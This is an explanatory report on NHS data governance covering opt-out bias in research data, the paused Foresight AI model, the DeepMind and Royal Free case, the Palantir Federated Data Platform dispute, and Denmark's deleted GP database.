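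Polls are a poor guide to who has opted out. In May 2026, 27% of 1,279 UK adults told Understanding Patient Data that they had opted out, about five times the rate on the English register. A smaller share of women than men reported opting out, but the register shows the opposite, so using the poll to adjust for sex would make the error worse. Comparing the patient records with a good random health survey would be more reliable, at least for the conditions the survey covers.

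### Models trained on the remaining records

A model trained on the patients who stayed in the data will reflect their risks. In the simplest case, with no other information about each patient, it would predict a 10% chance of the condition for everyone. That is 0.3 percentage points too low for the population and 6 points too low for the people who refused, and doctors could still use the model on them.

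A real model uses more information, such as a patient's age, diagnoses and prescriptions. If those explain why patients who opted out are more often ill, the model's predictions for them may be accurate even though their records were not in its training data. Weighting works under the same condition. The predictions become inaccurate when patients with identical histories have different risks and those at higher risk are more likely to have opted out.

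Developers may not notice if a model underestimates risk for people who opted out. They normally test it on records set aside before training, which come from the same dataset and so also exclude those people. Training the model on more records of the same kind would not help. Developers would need test data from people who had opted out but then agreed to this particular use, or from a study that recruited its participants separately. How they might offer people that choice depends on the design of the opt-out.

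### Whether a 5% loss matters

medConfidential argues that the best evidence shows no material effect from opt-outs, and that researchers' claims of damage are "always hypothetical". It points out that the COVID-19 collection left out everyone with a type 1 opt-out, and that nobody has reported a wrong result because of it. It also sees a contradiction in research bodies that want access to this collection while complaining that refusals make it worthless.

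Some of this is persuasive. If 5% of patients opt out, the error in an average is a twentieth of the difference between those who leave and those who stay. Even if 20% of leavers had a condition and only 10% of stayers did, the data would show a rate of 10% instead of 10.5%, which would rarely change a decision about where to put a clinic. Tazare and colleagues note that CPRD, which excludes people who opt out, was broadly representative by age, sex, deprivation and ethnicity up to May 2021, when the national opt-out rate was just under 3%.

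But the absence of reported errors is weaker evidence than medConfidential suggests, because nobody can detect this kind of error by examining the remaining records. medConfidential also says that the cancer register survived the national opt-out despite warnings that it would be destroyed. That example does not help its case, because the opt-out does not apply to the register.

Most national research is probably sound with 5% of people missing. The exceptions are studies of small groups, places with many refusals, and changes over time. The jump in refusals in June 2021 is a particular risk for studies of changes over time. If refusers had the condition at a rate of 16% throughout and the true national rate stayed at 10.3%, the rate in the data would have fallen from 10.14% to 10.00% as the new refusers left. With tens of millions of records, that fall would look far too large to be chance,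 even though nobody's health had changed.

The reassurance also depends on the rate staying near 5%. medConfidential cites polls in which close to half of people say they would opt out after hearing a neutral description of the current rules. People often don't do what they tell pollsters they would do. But if just the people who already believe they have opted out registered a refusal, the national rate would be about 27%, and the 1.5-point error from the single-area example would apply to the whole country.

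## Foresight and the reuse of records for AI training

By 2025, refusals had removed only a few per cent of England's patient records, which left plenty for training Foresight, a national AI model. But doctors' representatives objected that the GP records in it were meant for COVID-19 research, and NHS England paused the project within a week. An earlier dispute involving Google and a London hospital's records was also about what the data were for.

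### The Royal Free and DeepMind

In 2015 the Royal Free NHS trust gave DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients so that the company could build and test Streams, a kidney injury app. Streams applied a standard NHS formula to blood test results and alerted a clinician, and did not use AI. The trust did not ask patients for consent because it treated the transfer as part of their care.

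After a year-long investigation, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) ruled in July 2017 that the deal "failed to comply with data protection law", according to The Verge's *Google's DeepMind and UK hospitals made illegal deal for health data*. The trust had told patients too little for them to expect that their records would be used to test software, which is a different purpose from treating them. The ICO did not fine the trust but had it promise to establish a proper legal basis, assess the privacy risks and commission an outside audit. The trust and DeepMind had already replaced their original agreement.

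Andrew Prismall, one of the patients, later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of everyone whose records the trust had transferred. The High Court threw out the claim in 2023. Prismall appealed and lost again in December 2024, City AM reported. He could represent all 1.6 million people only if they shared the same claim, so the judges had to assess it by what had happened to the least affected patient. They saw no realistic prospect of success for a patient whose record held only trivial details. Patients may therefore be unable to win damages as a group even after the regulator has found a breach.

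By the time of Foresight, NHS England kept its national research data in a secure data environment and let outsiders work on the data there. Amazon Web Services and the software company Databricks supplied Foresight's computing power but could not access the data or the model. The project therefore avoided the most obvious problem with the DeepMind deal, in which a technology company held named patients' records.

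### How the model works

Researchers in London built the first Foresight from the records of about 1.5 million hospital patients. *Foresight* (2022) describes software that found diagnoses, drugs, procedures and findings in clinicians' notes, turned them into codes and forecast which codes would come next. The national version uses no notes, because NHS England's data contain only codes. Richard Dobson, one of the lead researchers, called these data "broad but shallow" in UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*.

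The team's slides, *Foresight* (Ellershaw, Tomlinson and Dobson, 2025), describe the national design. A patient's timeline begins with fixed facts about her, followed by codes for medical events that alternate with markers for the date and her age. The date matters because a chest infection in April 2020 could lead to very different care from one in April 2018.

To forecast a year, the software picks the next entry at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the timeline and repeats the process until the simulated year ends. It then starts again from the real timeline to simulate another possible future. If 80 of 1,000 simulated futures include a heart attack, the estimated risk is 8%. Rare outcomes need far more simulations, since a disease with a true risk of 1 in 10,000 would usually not appear in any of the 1,000.

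The researchers built Foresight using the architecture of Meta's Llama language model, meaning the arrangement of its calculations, but started with random parameters and trained them only on medical codes. Foresight therefore contains nothing that Meta's model had learned, so DESIblitz's description of it as "powered by Meta's Llama 2" is slightly misleading. Foresight is also small, with 243 million parameters against 7 billion in the smallest Llama 2, and eight graphics processors trained it in four days.

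That is about four parameters per patient, while the average patient contributed about 140 events, so the model cannot have stored most people's histories. These averages are approximate because the team's counts vary. The slides give about 8 billion events from 57 million people, and the poster *Foresight-SDE*, by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, gives 13 billion from 51 million.

The researchers planned to test predictions of about 1,500 diseases, both over all of 2023 and in the 30 days after a COVID-19 infection. One test, discrimination, measures how often the model gave a higher risk to a patient who developed a disease than to one who did not. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. Another, calibration, checks whether about one in ten of the patients given a 10% risk fell ill. A model can rank patients well and still overstate everyone's risk, so it needs to pass both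 tests.

They also planned to compare Foresight with a simple statistical model that uses the codes in a record but not their order. If the simple model performed as well, there would be little reason to train the large one.

### How a COVID-19 agreement came to cover Foresight

Foresight's training data combined eight datasets, and the dispute was about one of them, the GP collection. Government directions from 2020 provided the legal basis for this collection and ordered it for COVID-19 purposes. NHS England then shared the data, inside its secure environment, with a consortium studying COVID-19 and heart disease. The British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of the research charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), had formed the consortium.

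To start a project under this agreement, researchers applied to the centre's own board, which typically decided within a month. medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the ICO, says Foresight took this route and started in 2023.

Doctors were supposed to have a say through the GP Profession Advisory Group, which includes members from the BMA and the RCGP. NHS England told Digital Health News that this group had reviewed the data sharing agreement. medConfidential searched the published minutes and found discussions of the agreement in June 2020 and July 2021, but no mention of Foresight. Both accounts can be true, because the group had considered an agreement for COVID-19 research about two years before researchers relied on it to train a general AI model.

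The universities announced Foresight on 7 May 2025. On 29 May the Joint GP IT Committee, through which the BMA and the RCGP deal with NHS England on data, wrote that it was "very surprised and extremely concerned" to learn of the project. It questioned whether using the data was lawful and complained of an "apparent absence of strict governance arrangements", according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns* (2025). The committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the ICO. NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it, as Pulse's *NHS England pauses 'ground-breaking' AI project following GP data concerns* reported in early June.

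NHS England also ended the arrangement that let the centre approve its own projects. By medConfidential's count, more than 100 other projects had used it. Projects that the centre had approved but not yet started now had to go to NHS England's usual reviewers, the Advisory Group for Data, who declined to support most of them on 12 June. The objection to one AI model thus delayed several unrelated studies. The independent reviewers, applying the ordinary rules, reached different decisions from the centre's board, which suggests that the doctors had found a real weakness.

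### The regulator and the unfinished results

The ICO looked into a complaint from the BMA, and medConfidential sent its own in July 2025. The outcome is hard to establish. ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), an entry in the regulator's log of information requests, records that someone asked for the ICO's correspondence with NHS England about Foresight and that the ICO withheld part of it.

medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* gives the fullest account. It reports that the ICO found that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the data controller, which removed the basis of the complaint against HDR UK. It also reports that the ICO accepted NHS England's view of Foresight as a COVID-19 project, but found that the researchers had not followed NHS England's rules. On this account, neither side won outright. However, medConfidential was a party to the dispute and writes about HDR UK with open contempt,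 and the investigation report does not seem to be public.

Foresight was still on hold in late 2026. In August the researchers posted a preprint, a paper that has not been peer reviewed. In a passage that medConfidential quotes, they write that before the pause they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full dataset, and had calculated how well the predictions performed. They had not yet asked NHS England to check those figures for release, so the preprint contains no results.

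medConfidential concludes that the project "has no evidence of success". Readers certainly have none, but the missing figures are not evidence of failure either. Its criticism of the launch is more persuasive. NHS England's case study claims that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits", and two cabinet ministers praised the project, although no performance figures had left the secure environment. The researchers could ask the Advisory Group for Data to approve the project and had not done so by November, according to medConfidential.

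### Was it COVID-19 research?

Both sides agree on much of the security. medConfidential accepts that the model remains in a locked folder under NHS England's control and writes that the project "could have been done safely". The researchers point out that no patient data left the environment and that NHS staff must check any results before release. These protections limit who can see the records but do not settle what the researchers may use them for, which was the doctors' main objection.

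The researchers have a reasonable argument that Foresight was COVID-19 research. They designed the tests around the pandemic, and the directions covered its indirect effects, such as missed diagnoses, as well as infections. In *From medical history to medical foresight* (Real World Data Science, 2025), Will Browne, who co-founded a health technology company, argues that a model of this kind is probably the best way to predict COVID-19 outcomes. He objects to stopping research "based solely on the sophistication of the method".

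The doctors' published objections were to the purpose and the failure to tell them, so they would have applied to a simpler method too. In *SurvivEHR*, Gadd, Gokhale and colleagues trained a similar generative model on 7.6 billion coded events from 23 million patients in UK primary care. Researchers could therefore train such models on GP records without using England's COVID-19 collection.

The project's stated aims also weaken the researchers' argument. Their slides list three aims, and only one, predicting COVID-19 outcomes, is about the pandemic. The other two are to show that the NHS can train AI on national data and to stimulate debate about using its data to improve all care. The British Heart Foundation's launch statement, *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, is mostly about heart attacks, hospital admissions and prevention. It describes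 the model as "currently restricted to COVID-related research" only near the end, in a sentence about widening the model's scope.

It is harder to limit health records to one purpose when they are used to train a general model. An ordinary COVID-19 study produces findings about COVID-19, whereas Foresight can forecast anything in its vocabulary, from a birth to a hip replacement. Its researchers can promise to use it only for research on the pandemic, but the model has already learned to forecast the other events. The doctors had reason to want a say before training, when it was still possible to decide what the model would learn.

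The researchers also argue that patients could benefit. Chris Tomlinson, who led the work at UCL, argued that a model must be trained on data from minority groups and people with rare diseases to work for them, and smaller datasets often contain too few such patients. That is a good reason to want national data, but it does not show that the predictions would improve anyone's health. Browne, who supports the project, cites a British trial of a tool that predicted hospital admissions accurately but raised costs and did not significantly reduce admissions. Only 2.4% of the 950 medical AI products that American regulators had approved by August 2024 had support from a randomised trial.

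### Which refusals counted

Foresight used hospital and vaccination records as well as GP data, and neither English opt-out kept a patient out of all of them.

| Refusal on file | GP data in Foresight | Hospital and vaccination data in Foresight |
|---|---|---|
| None | Included | Included |
| National data opt-out only | Included | Included |
| Type 1 opt-out only | Left out from the date the practice recorded it | Included |
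| Both | Left out from the date of the type 1 opt-out | Included |

The table relies on ZME Science's report that the opt-out did not cover hospital visits, vaccinations or national registries. If so, NHS England's assurance that people who refused to share GP data are not in Foresight is true only of their GP records, unless the researchers also removed their other records. If they did not, the training data included some patients who seemed to arrive in hospital without ever having seen a GP, and the model could underestimate how much a GP's earlier diagnosis helps to predict an admission.

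NHS England's reason for not applying the national opt-out was that the data were de-identified. In its complaint, medConfidential gives a different reason, an exception for pandemic work, which it accepts was legitimate for genuine COVID-19 projects. If Foresight was not really COVID-19 research, that exception would not apply, but NHS England could still argue that de-identified data fall outside the opt-out. medConfidential adds that NHS England itself decides not to apply the opt-out, without asking researchers whether they would prefer to exclude people who have opted out.

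The charge that refusals were "not applied" is accurate for the national opt-out, though NHS England probably followed its own rules. Under those rules, patients could not refuse the use of their hospital records for AI training.

### Doctors as gatekeepers

The Joint GP IT Committee had no legal power to stop Foresight. RCGP (2025) quoted its chair, Kamila Hawthorne, as objecting on behalf of GPs "as data controllers", but practices do not control the national copy. The committee's influence came from two promises made when the collection began: that the data would serve COVID-19 purposes, and that NHS England would consult the profession about requests to use them. Without these promises, the committee could have called an AI model unwise, but would have found it much harder to argue that NHS England had broken its word.

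NHS England also needs practices to cooperate with later programmes, and doctors can influence whether patients opt out. Even if a government orders practices to supply data, it cannot easily stop GPs from telling patients how to refuse. Pulse reported that the BMA, in a letter about another NHS data system, warned regional health boards that if it saw evidence of improper use, it would support GPs in reminding patients of their right to opt out.

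Patients reacted much less visibly than in 2021. The national opt-out rate barely rose between November 2024 and May 2026, a period that includes the whole dispute and much other news about NHS data. A programme can evidently lose the cooperation it needs while almost everyone's records remain available, so opt-out figures alone would not have revealed the problem.

The case is better evidence that promises have lasting effects than that distrust carried over from care.data. In the statements that Pulse and the RCGP published, the doctors' leaders mentioned neither care.data nor the 2021 plan. Memories of those schemes may have made them quicker to object, but being left out of a decision they expected to see is enough to explain the letter.

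Their objection does not mean that they opposed every wider use of GP data. In March 2024 Michael Chapman of NHS England had shown the same committee a plan to allow research beyond COVID-19 through OpenSAFELY, a platform that runs researchers' code on GP records without letting them browse the records. In its reply, the Joint GP IT Committee (2024) thanked him for attending and noted that the plan included a professional advisory group. NHS England approved the expansion in 2025 and wrote to practices about it in May, the month the universities announced Foresight. This shows that NHS England knew how to consult the committee about a wider use of GP data, but it does not prove that the committee would have accepted Foresight if asked in 2023, because OpenSAFELY is a different kind of system.

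The professionals who control access to records do not necessarily speak for patients. The committee had not polled patients, some of whom would probably have welcomed a model that might warn them of a heart attack. Meanwhile, ministers have been reducing the profession's control. In November 2025 MediFormatica reported that the Department of Health and Social Care planned to open the pandemic data to other research despite doctors' concerns. The department did so in February 2026 for volunteers who had consented.

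## The Federated Data Platform and distrust of a supplier

Doctors objected to Foresight because of what researchers were doing with GP records. Many critics of the Federated Data Platform object instead to its supplier, Palantir, which also works for the Israeli military and for US immigration enforcement. They accept the platform's purpose, which is to help the NHS see data from separate systems in one place.

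### What the platform does

A hospital may keep its waiting list in one computer system, its operating theatre schedule in another and its bed numbers in a third. To book an operation, staff may have to open all three or copy the details into a spreadsheet. The Federated Data Platform sits on top of these systems and shows their data together. In a briefing for MPs, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, Powell (2026) calls it an overlay because it does not copy everything into one central database.

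Hospital trusts choose from a range of tools, including one that helps fill theatre lists, one that tracks cancer patients' care, and OPTICA, which helps staff plan when inpatients can go home. NHS England also uses the platform to run vaccination programmes. The platform is not a research database, and Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who chairs the Open Data Institute, told MPs that he would want much stricter controls before anyone used it as one.

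Each participating trust has its own version of the platform, called an instance, and is the data controller for it. Regional health boards also have instances. NHS England runs a national instance for planning, which receives data without names or NHS numbers. Trusts first send the data to a separate area, the National Data Integration Tenant. According to NHS England's *National Data Integration Tenant (NDIT) Federated Data Platform (FDP) product privacy notice*, trusts use it to submit data that the law requires them to provide, some of which identifies patients. NHS England removes the identifiers there before using the data elsewhere on the national platform.

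The national data opt-out does not apply to any of this. In *NHS*, a minister's answer to Parliament, Smyth (2025) explains that local instances use confidential patient information only for direct care, which the opt-out has never covered, and that the national instance uses none. The identifiable data in the integration tenant fall outside the opt-out because the law requires trusts to supply them.

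Patients therefore have no simple way to keep their records out of the platform. In 2023 a health minister, Lord Markham, promised to reform the opt-out and clarify how it applied to the platform, according to Foxglove's *We ask Rishi Sunak to hit pause on the Federated Data Platform*. A petition for a separate opt-out from the platform, *Introduce an NHS data opt-out & require a consultation for system expansions*, has drawn only 2,261 signatures on the UK Parliament website.

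### The contract and its critics

Palantir started working with NHS data in 2020, on a COVID-19 data store. Foxglove, a group that campaigns through the courts, challenged those deals and has opposed the company ever since (Hegarty, 2026, *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*). In November 2023 NHS England awarded the platform contract, worth up to £330 million over seven years, to a group led by Palantir. The group included PwC, which had reviewed HSCIC's data releases during the care.data dispute.

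The contract began in March 2024 with a three-year commitment. It would have ended in March 2027 if ministers had not chosen to extend it, although politicians called that date a break clause. Ministers had until December 2026 to decide.

Some of the criticism came from inside the health service. In February 2025 the network of NHS chief analysts wrote to NHS England that it was important not to confuse the need for a platform with the choice of supplier (Farr, 2025, *Letter from Chief Data and Analytical Officers' Network (CDAON) to NHS England*). In May 2026 a group of NHS analysts launched an open letter against the platform (openDemocracy, 2026, *We’re NHS analysts organising together against Palantir. Here’s why*).

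On 16 June 2026 the Commons Health and Social Care Committee questioned independent experts, officials and the minister then responsible, Preet Kaur Gill (Health and Social Care Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Gill said the NHS could not choose suppliers by "political preference or opinion", and that patients cared about who controlled their data, which the NHS did. The committee's chair, Layla Moran, said some staff were refusing to use the platform because Palantir ran it. Gill denied this and said 139 trusts were live on the system. As Moran replied, both could be true, since a trust can sign up while some of its doctors object.

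The Health Committee wrote to Gill in July, urging the government to find an alternative to Palantir by the spring in the "interest of public confidence", according to Morning Star's *Health Committee urges government to cut ties with Palantir*. A second Commons committee recommended against an extension.

### What the documents said about access

NHS England then gave its critics a new argument. Organisations that plan to use sensitive data write a data protection impact assessment to describe who will see the data and how they will limit the risks. NHS England's published assessment for the integration tenant mentioned only its own staff as having access to identifiable records. Some suppliers' staff also had access, including three Palantir engineers with administrator rights. The minister later said the engineers were there for technical support.

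Many members of the public wrote to the National Data Guardian, Nicola Byrne, about contractors' access (National Data Guardian, 2026), and Byrne raised the assessment with NHS England. *NHS England admits it hid Palantir's access to patient data* (Stan, 2026) reports that NHS England apologised in July for the error and "any confusion this has caused". Gill had told MPs in June that she was "very sorry", but later in the same session she called it a clarification and not a mistake.

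The word "hid" in Stan's headline is probably too strong. Ayub Bhayat, the NHS England director in charge of the platform, told MPs that the website had described the access correctly since January 2024. He also said that NHS England logged all access and reviewed contractors' permissions every three months. But the people who check these logs work for NHS England, although in a separate team, and Stan reports that the privacy watchdog could not verify that the access was necessary. Nobody has shown that an engineer misused a record. The error still matters because ministers answered concerns about Palantir mainly by saying that the NHS controlled access, and NHS England had described that access wrongly in the document meant to explain it.

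### Does the platform work?

The government has said the platform could bring benefits of up to £2.4 billion over time. Palantir says that trusts using its software have recorded 117,000 additional operations, a figure that comes from comparing trusts before and after they adopted it. NHS England wrote of this kind of comparison, in notes quoted by Foxglove: "We cannot therefore draw conclusions about cause and effect." Hospitals were still recovering from the pandemic when the rollout began, so many would probably have done more operations anyway.

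The evidence for OPTICA, the discharge tool, is better because NHS England also looked at trusts that did not use it. *NHS data counters claims* (Koopman, 2026) describes an unpublished NHS England analysis of the number of days long-stay patients spent waiting to leave hospital. The number fell by 14.1% to 14.9% at trusts with the tool and rose by 2.9% to 3.5% at the others. It fell by 28% for patients whom staff managed directly through OPTICA.

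The Health Foundation, a health care research charity, analysed the same tool and found "no noticeable improvement". NHS England replied that the charity had included many short stays, for which the tool was not mainly designed. Both findings could be correct, since a benefit to long-stay patients might not show up in an average across all patients. But trusts were not assigned the tool at random. A trust that adopts discharge software may also be hiring more discharge staff, and NHS England's estimate of the software's effect would include the effect of those staff.

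The platform seems to help most where hospitals had least to start with. Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for NHS Greater Manchester, told the committee that trusts which had relied on spreadsheets and paper were benefiting. He also explained that a shorter waiting list can be misleading. The software can quickly find people on the list who have died or already had their treatment, and removing them shortens the list without getting anyone else an operation sooner.

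Uptake is also hard to establish. NHS England says 142 trusts are live on the platform and 137 report benefits. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Palantir NHS data platform unused at 29 trusts listed as benefiting* that 29 of the listed trusts said they had not gone live or did not use any of the applications. One, University Hospitals of North Midlands, did not intend to introduce the platform. Medact, a health charity that campaigns against Palantir's role, collected these answers through freedom of information requests.

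NHS England has said that its list includes trusts that use the platform only for back-office data work. For example, it counts Torbay and South Devon as live because the trust's systems for submitting data are in place. That definition of "live" is technically reasonable, but most people who read that a hospital is "realising benefits" would assume its staff use the software. The statistics regulator did not find defects serious enough to make NHS England withdraw its evidence.

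Imperial College London is carrying out an independent evaluation that might settle some of this, but its final report is not due until 2029. Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust told the committee that without such work it was very difficult to know what would have happened anyway.

### The decision to keep Palantir until 2029

On 16 November 2026 James Frith, who had replaced Gill, told MPs that the government would extend the contract by two years, to March 2029. The search for a new supplier will begin in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months, according to *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026). Ministers may therefore have to choose the new supplier before they see the evaluation's final results. Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" but did not say whether Palantir could bid again.

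The main argument for the extension was that changing suppliers would be slow and disruptive. Rob Thompson, the health department's chief digital officer, had told the committee that a change can take one to three years, during which the NHS would have to stop improving the old platform so that the new one could catch up. The original procurement took more than 15 months. In early November, Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that an official review had found it too disruptive to switch within four months.

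Hegarty (2026), in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract*, replies that nobody needed to switch in four months, because the contract obliges Palantir to keep supporting the service for up to 24 months after it ends. If the contract had ended in March 2027, that support could have lasted until March 2029, when the extended contract will finish. So ministers could have ended the contract without shutting down the platform, although Palantir might have stayed in the NHS just as long. An early decision to leave would mainly have discouraged trusts from building more of their work on software they would soon have to replace.

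Trusts that had very little before the platform have gained the most from it, but Hennessy agreed with Moran that they were now also at the greatest risk of being locked into it. Frith says the NHS owns the intellectual property in the data models and products and could move them elsewhere. Hennessy thought moving them would be harder than that suggests, because trusts would leave behind some of the tools they had used to build their systems.

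Neither side considered the matter closed. In *Palantir* (2026), the Doctors' Association UK (DAUK), a campaign group, called the extension a missed opportunity. The group backed a joint statement asking trusts and regional boards to stop using the platform or stop expanding their use of it. If many did so, the platform could lose support among staff well before the contract ended.

### The minister's letter

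Frith had already written to Moran in August that he was "concerned about mistrust of Palantir" and its possible effect on people's willingness to share data with the NHS, according to The Next Web. He said the mistrust was also weakening health professionals' support for the platform. He reported a small spike in national data opt-outs when the platform was announced in 2023, and a larger rise in 2026.

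| Period | Extra national opt-outs | Share of England's 57 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Platform announced, 2023 | about 20,000 | 0.04% |
| Four months before the letter, 2026 | about 60,000 | 0.1% |
| June 2021, during the GP data plan | 1,275,153 | 2.2% |

The 2026 rise averaged 15,000 people a month, so people opted out about 85 times as fast in June 2021. That average may still overstate the effect of the dispute, because some people opt out every month for other reasons. Between November 2024 and May 2026, the register grew by roughly 8,000 people a month. If the 60,000 includes everyone who opted out in those four months, about half might have done so without any new controversy.

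Frith blamed media interest for the rise, but that is hard to separate from the programme's own conduct. During those months, the media were reporting the committee's hearing, the doubts about the benefits and NHS England's error over access. A patient who opted out after reading about the error was responding to both the coverage and the error itself. The register does not record people's reasons for opting out, so it cannot be used to identify these patients.

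The loss of professional support may matter more than the opt-outs. At the June hearing, the MP Jen Craft cited a *Guardian* report that officials had warned the previous health secretary that Palantir's public profile would make it harder to develop the platform further and to bring in local GP data. GP practices control those records, so their reluctance could hold back the platform even if very few patients opted out.

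### What people distrust

People who object to the platform may distrust Palantir, the government or data sharing in general, and changing the supplier would satisfy only some of them.

There is plenty of evidence that people distrust Palantir. By the end of September 2026, more than 44,000 people had filed formal objections, according to *Palantir NHS data platform* (Stanciuc, 2026). They used article 21 of the UK's data protection law, under which an organisation must stop using a person's data unless it can show compelling legitimate grounds to continue. They argued that Palantir's involvement undermined trust in the confidentiality of NHS data. Separately, Medact says more than 85,000 patients have complained to their hospitals. These figures come from organised campaigns, so they show that many people will act against the platform when someone makes it easy, but they don't show what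 the average patient thinks.

Besides the handling of records, campaigners object to Palantir's work for the Israeli military and US immigration enforcement. Hegarty also cites the view of Palantir's co-founder Peter Thiel that freedom and democracy are incompatible. Louis Mosley, a Palantir executive, has said that the company's technology helped to locate hostages in Gaza and was not used for military targeting. The company also says that it handles patient data only on the NHS's instructions and that the data stay in the UK. If true, these data safeguards should reassure a patient who fears that Palantir will exploit her medical history, but not one who does not want the NHS to pay Palantir at all.

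This kind of distrust doesn't depend on an earlier NHS failure, because Palantir's other customers would be controversial even if care.data had succeeded. The clearest link to the earlier scheme is who organised the opposition. 38 Degrees, which coordinated the 44,000 objections, had threatened to organise refusals of care.data in 2014, so it did not have to build a campaign from nothing.

Distrust of the government has separate causes. NHS England wrote the inaccurate assessment and published the disputed list of trusts. Any doubts about whether officials describe the platform honestly would remain if the supplier changed. The government added to the confusion when its October 2025 guidance told trusts they should adopt the platform, but officials told the committee in June that this was not compulsory and that trusts with better tools could keep them.

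There is less evidence that most people object to joining up health records. The regional board in Greater Manchester links hospital data with GP and social care records, which are arguably more sensitive than much of what the platform contains. It built its own system with other suppliers' technology. Hennessy said the board had spent a lot of time earning public acceptance for including GP data, and that it respects opt-outs. He was describing his own organisation and gave no figures for refusals, so his account is only suggestive. Patients there may also have heard less about their local system than about Palantir.

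A change of supplier in 2029 would provide a better test. If new refusals and objections then fell sharply, Palantir would probably have been the main cause. If they continued at the same rate, the more likely cause would be the NHS's conduct or data sharing itself.

### Refusals that miss the platform

Suppose a patient reads in July 2026 that Palantir engineers can see identifiable records. She registers a national data opt-out in the NHS App, hoping to keep her data out of the Federated Data Platform. Her hospital continues to use the platform to manage her appointments, and still sends NHS England the data that the law requires. But her new data no longer reach the drug safety studies that use the Clinical Practice Research Datalink.

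| What a patient can do | Effect on the platform | Effect on research elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Register a national data opt-out | None while current uses fall outside it | Removes her confidential data from most studies |
| Register a type 1 opt-out | Little, since the platform mainly uses hospital data | Keeps her GP record out |
| Object under article 21 | NHS England must stop using her data or show compelling grounds to continue | None |
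| Complain to her hospital | Depends on the hospital's response | None |

The refusal that is easiest to register therefore has no effect on the platform and does the most harm to research. An article 21 objection applies more directly to the platform, but patients are less likely to know about it, and NHS England may decide that it has good enough grounds to continue processing their data. It told the *Guardian* only that it would respond in line with the law.

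The damage so far is very small. At the rates in the earlier example (16% of refusers ill, 10% of everyone else), losing another 0.1% of the population would add about 0.006 percentage points to the error in a national average. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 has about 570 patients in England, and a national study would lose, on average, fewer than one of them. Frith warned that the government might not achieve the benefits of its ten-year health plan "if patients stop sharing their data", but that would take far more refusals than this.

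The opt-outs may still have had some political effect, since Frith cited them as a reason for concern. A patient who opted out so that ministers would notice her objection partly succeeded. But her opt-out also withholds her data from researchers who had no part in choosing Palantir, and it will continue to do so after the company's contract ends unless she opts back in.

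## What followed failed programmes in five other countries

England will not know until 2029 at the earliest whether a new supplier makes people more willing to accept the Federated Data Platform. Denmark, the United States, Iceland, the Netherlands and Australia all faced serious opposition to a national data programme earlier, and enough time has passed to see what came next. In four of the five, the original aim survived or came back, usually in a narrower form.

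### Denmark: eleven years to rebuild a GP register

Danish GPs built their national database, DAMD, to find out how well they were treating people with chronic illnesses. One of its developers told Wadmann and Hoeyer (*Dangers of the digital fit*, 2018) that a doctor might have 20 well-treated diabetic patients and not notice the other 50. Software called Sentinel Datafangst, or "data catch", copied coded entries from a practice's records every day. DAK-E, a quality unit set up by the GPs' organisation and the regional health authorities, turned them into reports for the practice. Even a GP who later led the opposition said the reports had given her "a fantastic overview".

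Other people soon wanted the data, and about 80 research projects used them in anonymised form. In 2010 the regions, which helped to pay for the database, negotiated an agreement that made the software compulsory and let patients read their coded data on a website. The website showed some codes for mental strain as pyromania. Regional officials then asked for figures on individual doctors' performance. DAK-E refused, but the requests alone alarmed many GPs. The government also hoped that health data would stimulate economic growth.

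Wadmann and Hoeyer, who interviewed 15 people involved, argue that the software caused trouble because it was convenient. New uses of the data required no extra work from GPs, so most didn't notice them, and nobody found out in time that GPs would object. One GP said she had coded everything for ten years before she realised how much data was leaving her practice.

In 2013, talks between the GPs and the regions broke down, and the government prepared a law that would fine doctors for not reporting. The day before the law took effect, two GPs and about 70 colleagues uninstalled the software together and publicised the protest on Facebook. By the late summer of 2014, news outlets were widely reporting that GPs had been sending information about patients' sexual and money problems to a national database without consent. About 20,000 people asked to opt out.

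The database also had a legal defect. Danish law let an approved quality database collect patients' data without consent, but only for defined groups of patients. In March 2007 the national health board approved a database for diabetes and told the developers to apply separately for each further disease. By December 2012 they also had approval for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), heart failure and depression. But the software collected coded data on every patient. The approving body's own inquiry, Statens Serum Institut's *Udredning vedr. ansøgninger om godkendelse af DAMD som klinisk kvalitetsdatabase* (2014), found that the authorities had known this since 2007. They had treated the extra data as a matter for data protection law and did not pursue it. Collection stopped in October 2014, after just over seven years by Hartlev and Wadmann's (2018) count.

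#### The fight over deletion

Officials then disagreed about what to do with the data. The National Archives wanted to keep them, and the culture minister proposed to lock them away for up to 230 years, according to *Denmark plans to preserve illegally collected medical data* (2015) by the digital rights group EDRi. The Region of Southern Denmark, the data controller, announced that it would delete everything at noon on 24 March 2015. The ministry hurried through an order to stop the deletion.

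In May the minister gave way. According to a parliamentary committee's report, Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om ændring af arkivloven* (2015), restoring trust between doctors and patients mattered more in this exceptional case than preserving a historical record. Parliament exempted the unauthorised data from archiving, and the region deleted them. Accounts of DAMD therefore date its end differently. Wadmann and Hoeyer give 2014, when collection stopped, and Burnett (2022), in *Health Data Ecosystems*, gives 2015.

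The data on the four approved diseases were lawful, but they did not allow the programme to continue. The health ministry, Sundheds- og Ældreministeriet, told Parliament in 2016 that the approvals had lapsed in February 2015, along with GPs' duty to report.

Henrik Schroll, a former director of DAK-E, protested that the authorities had always led his unit to believe its permissions were in order. A parliamentary committee published his statement, *Dansk AlmenMedicinsk Database*, in which he wrote that more than 50 research projects were under way and that deletion would set back research in general practice by at least ten years. His estimate was about right, though he had an obvious interest in making it.

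#### What researchers have in 2026

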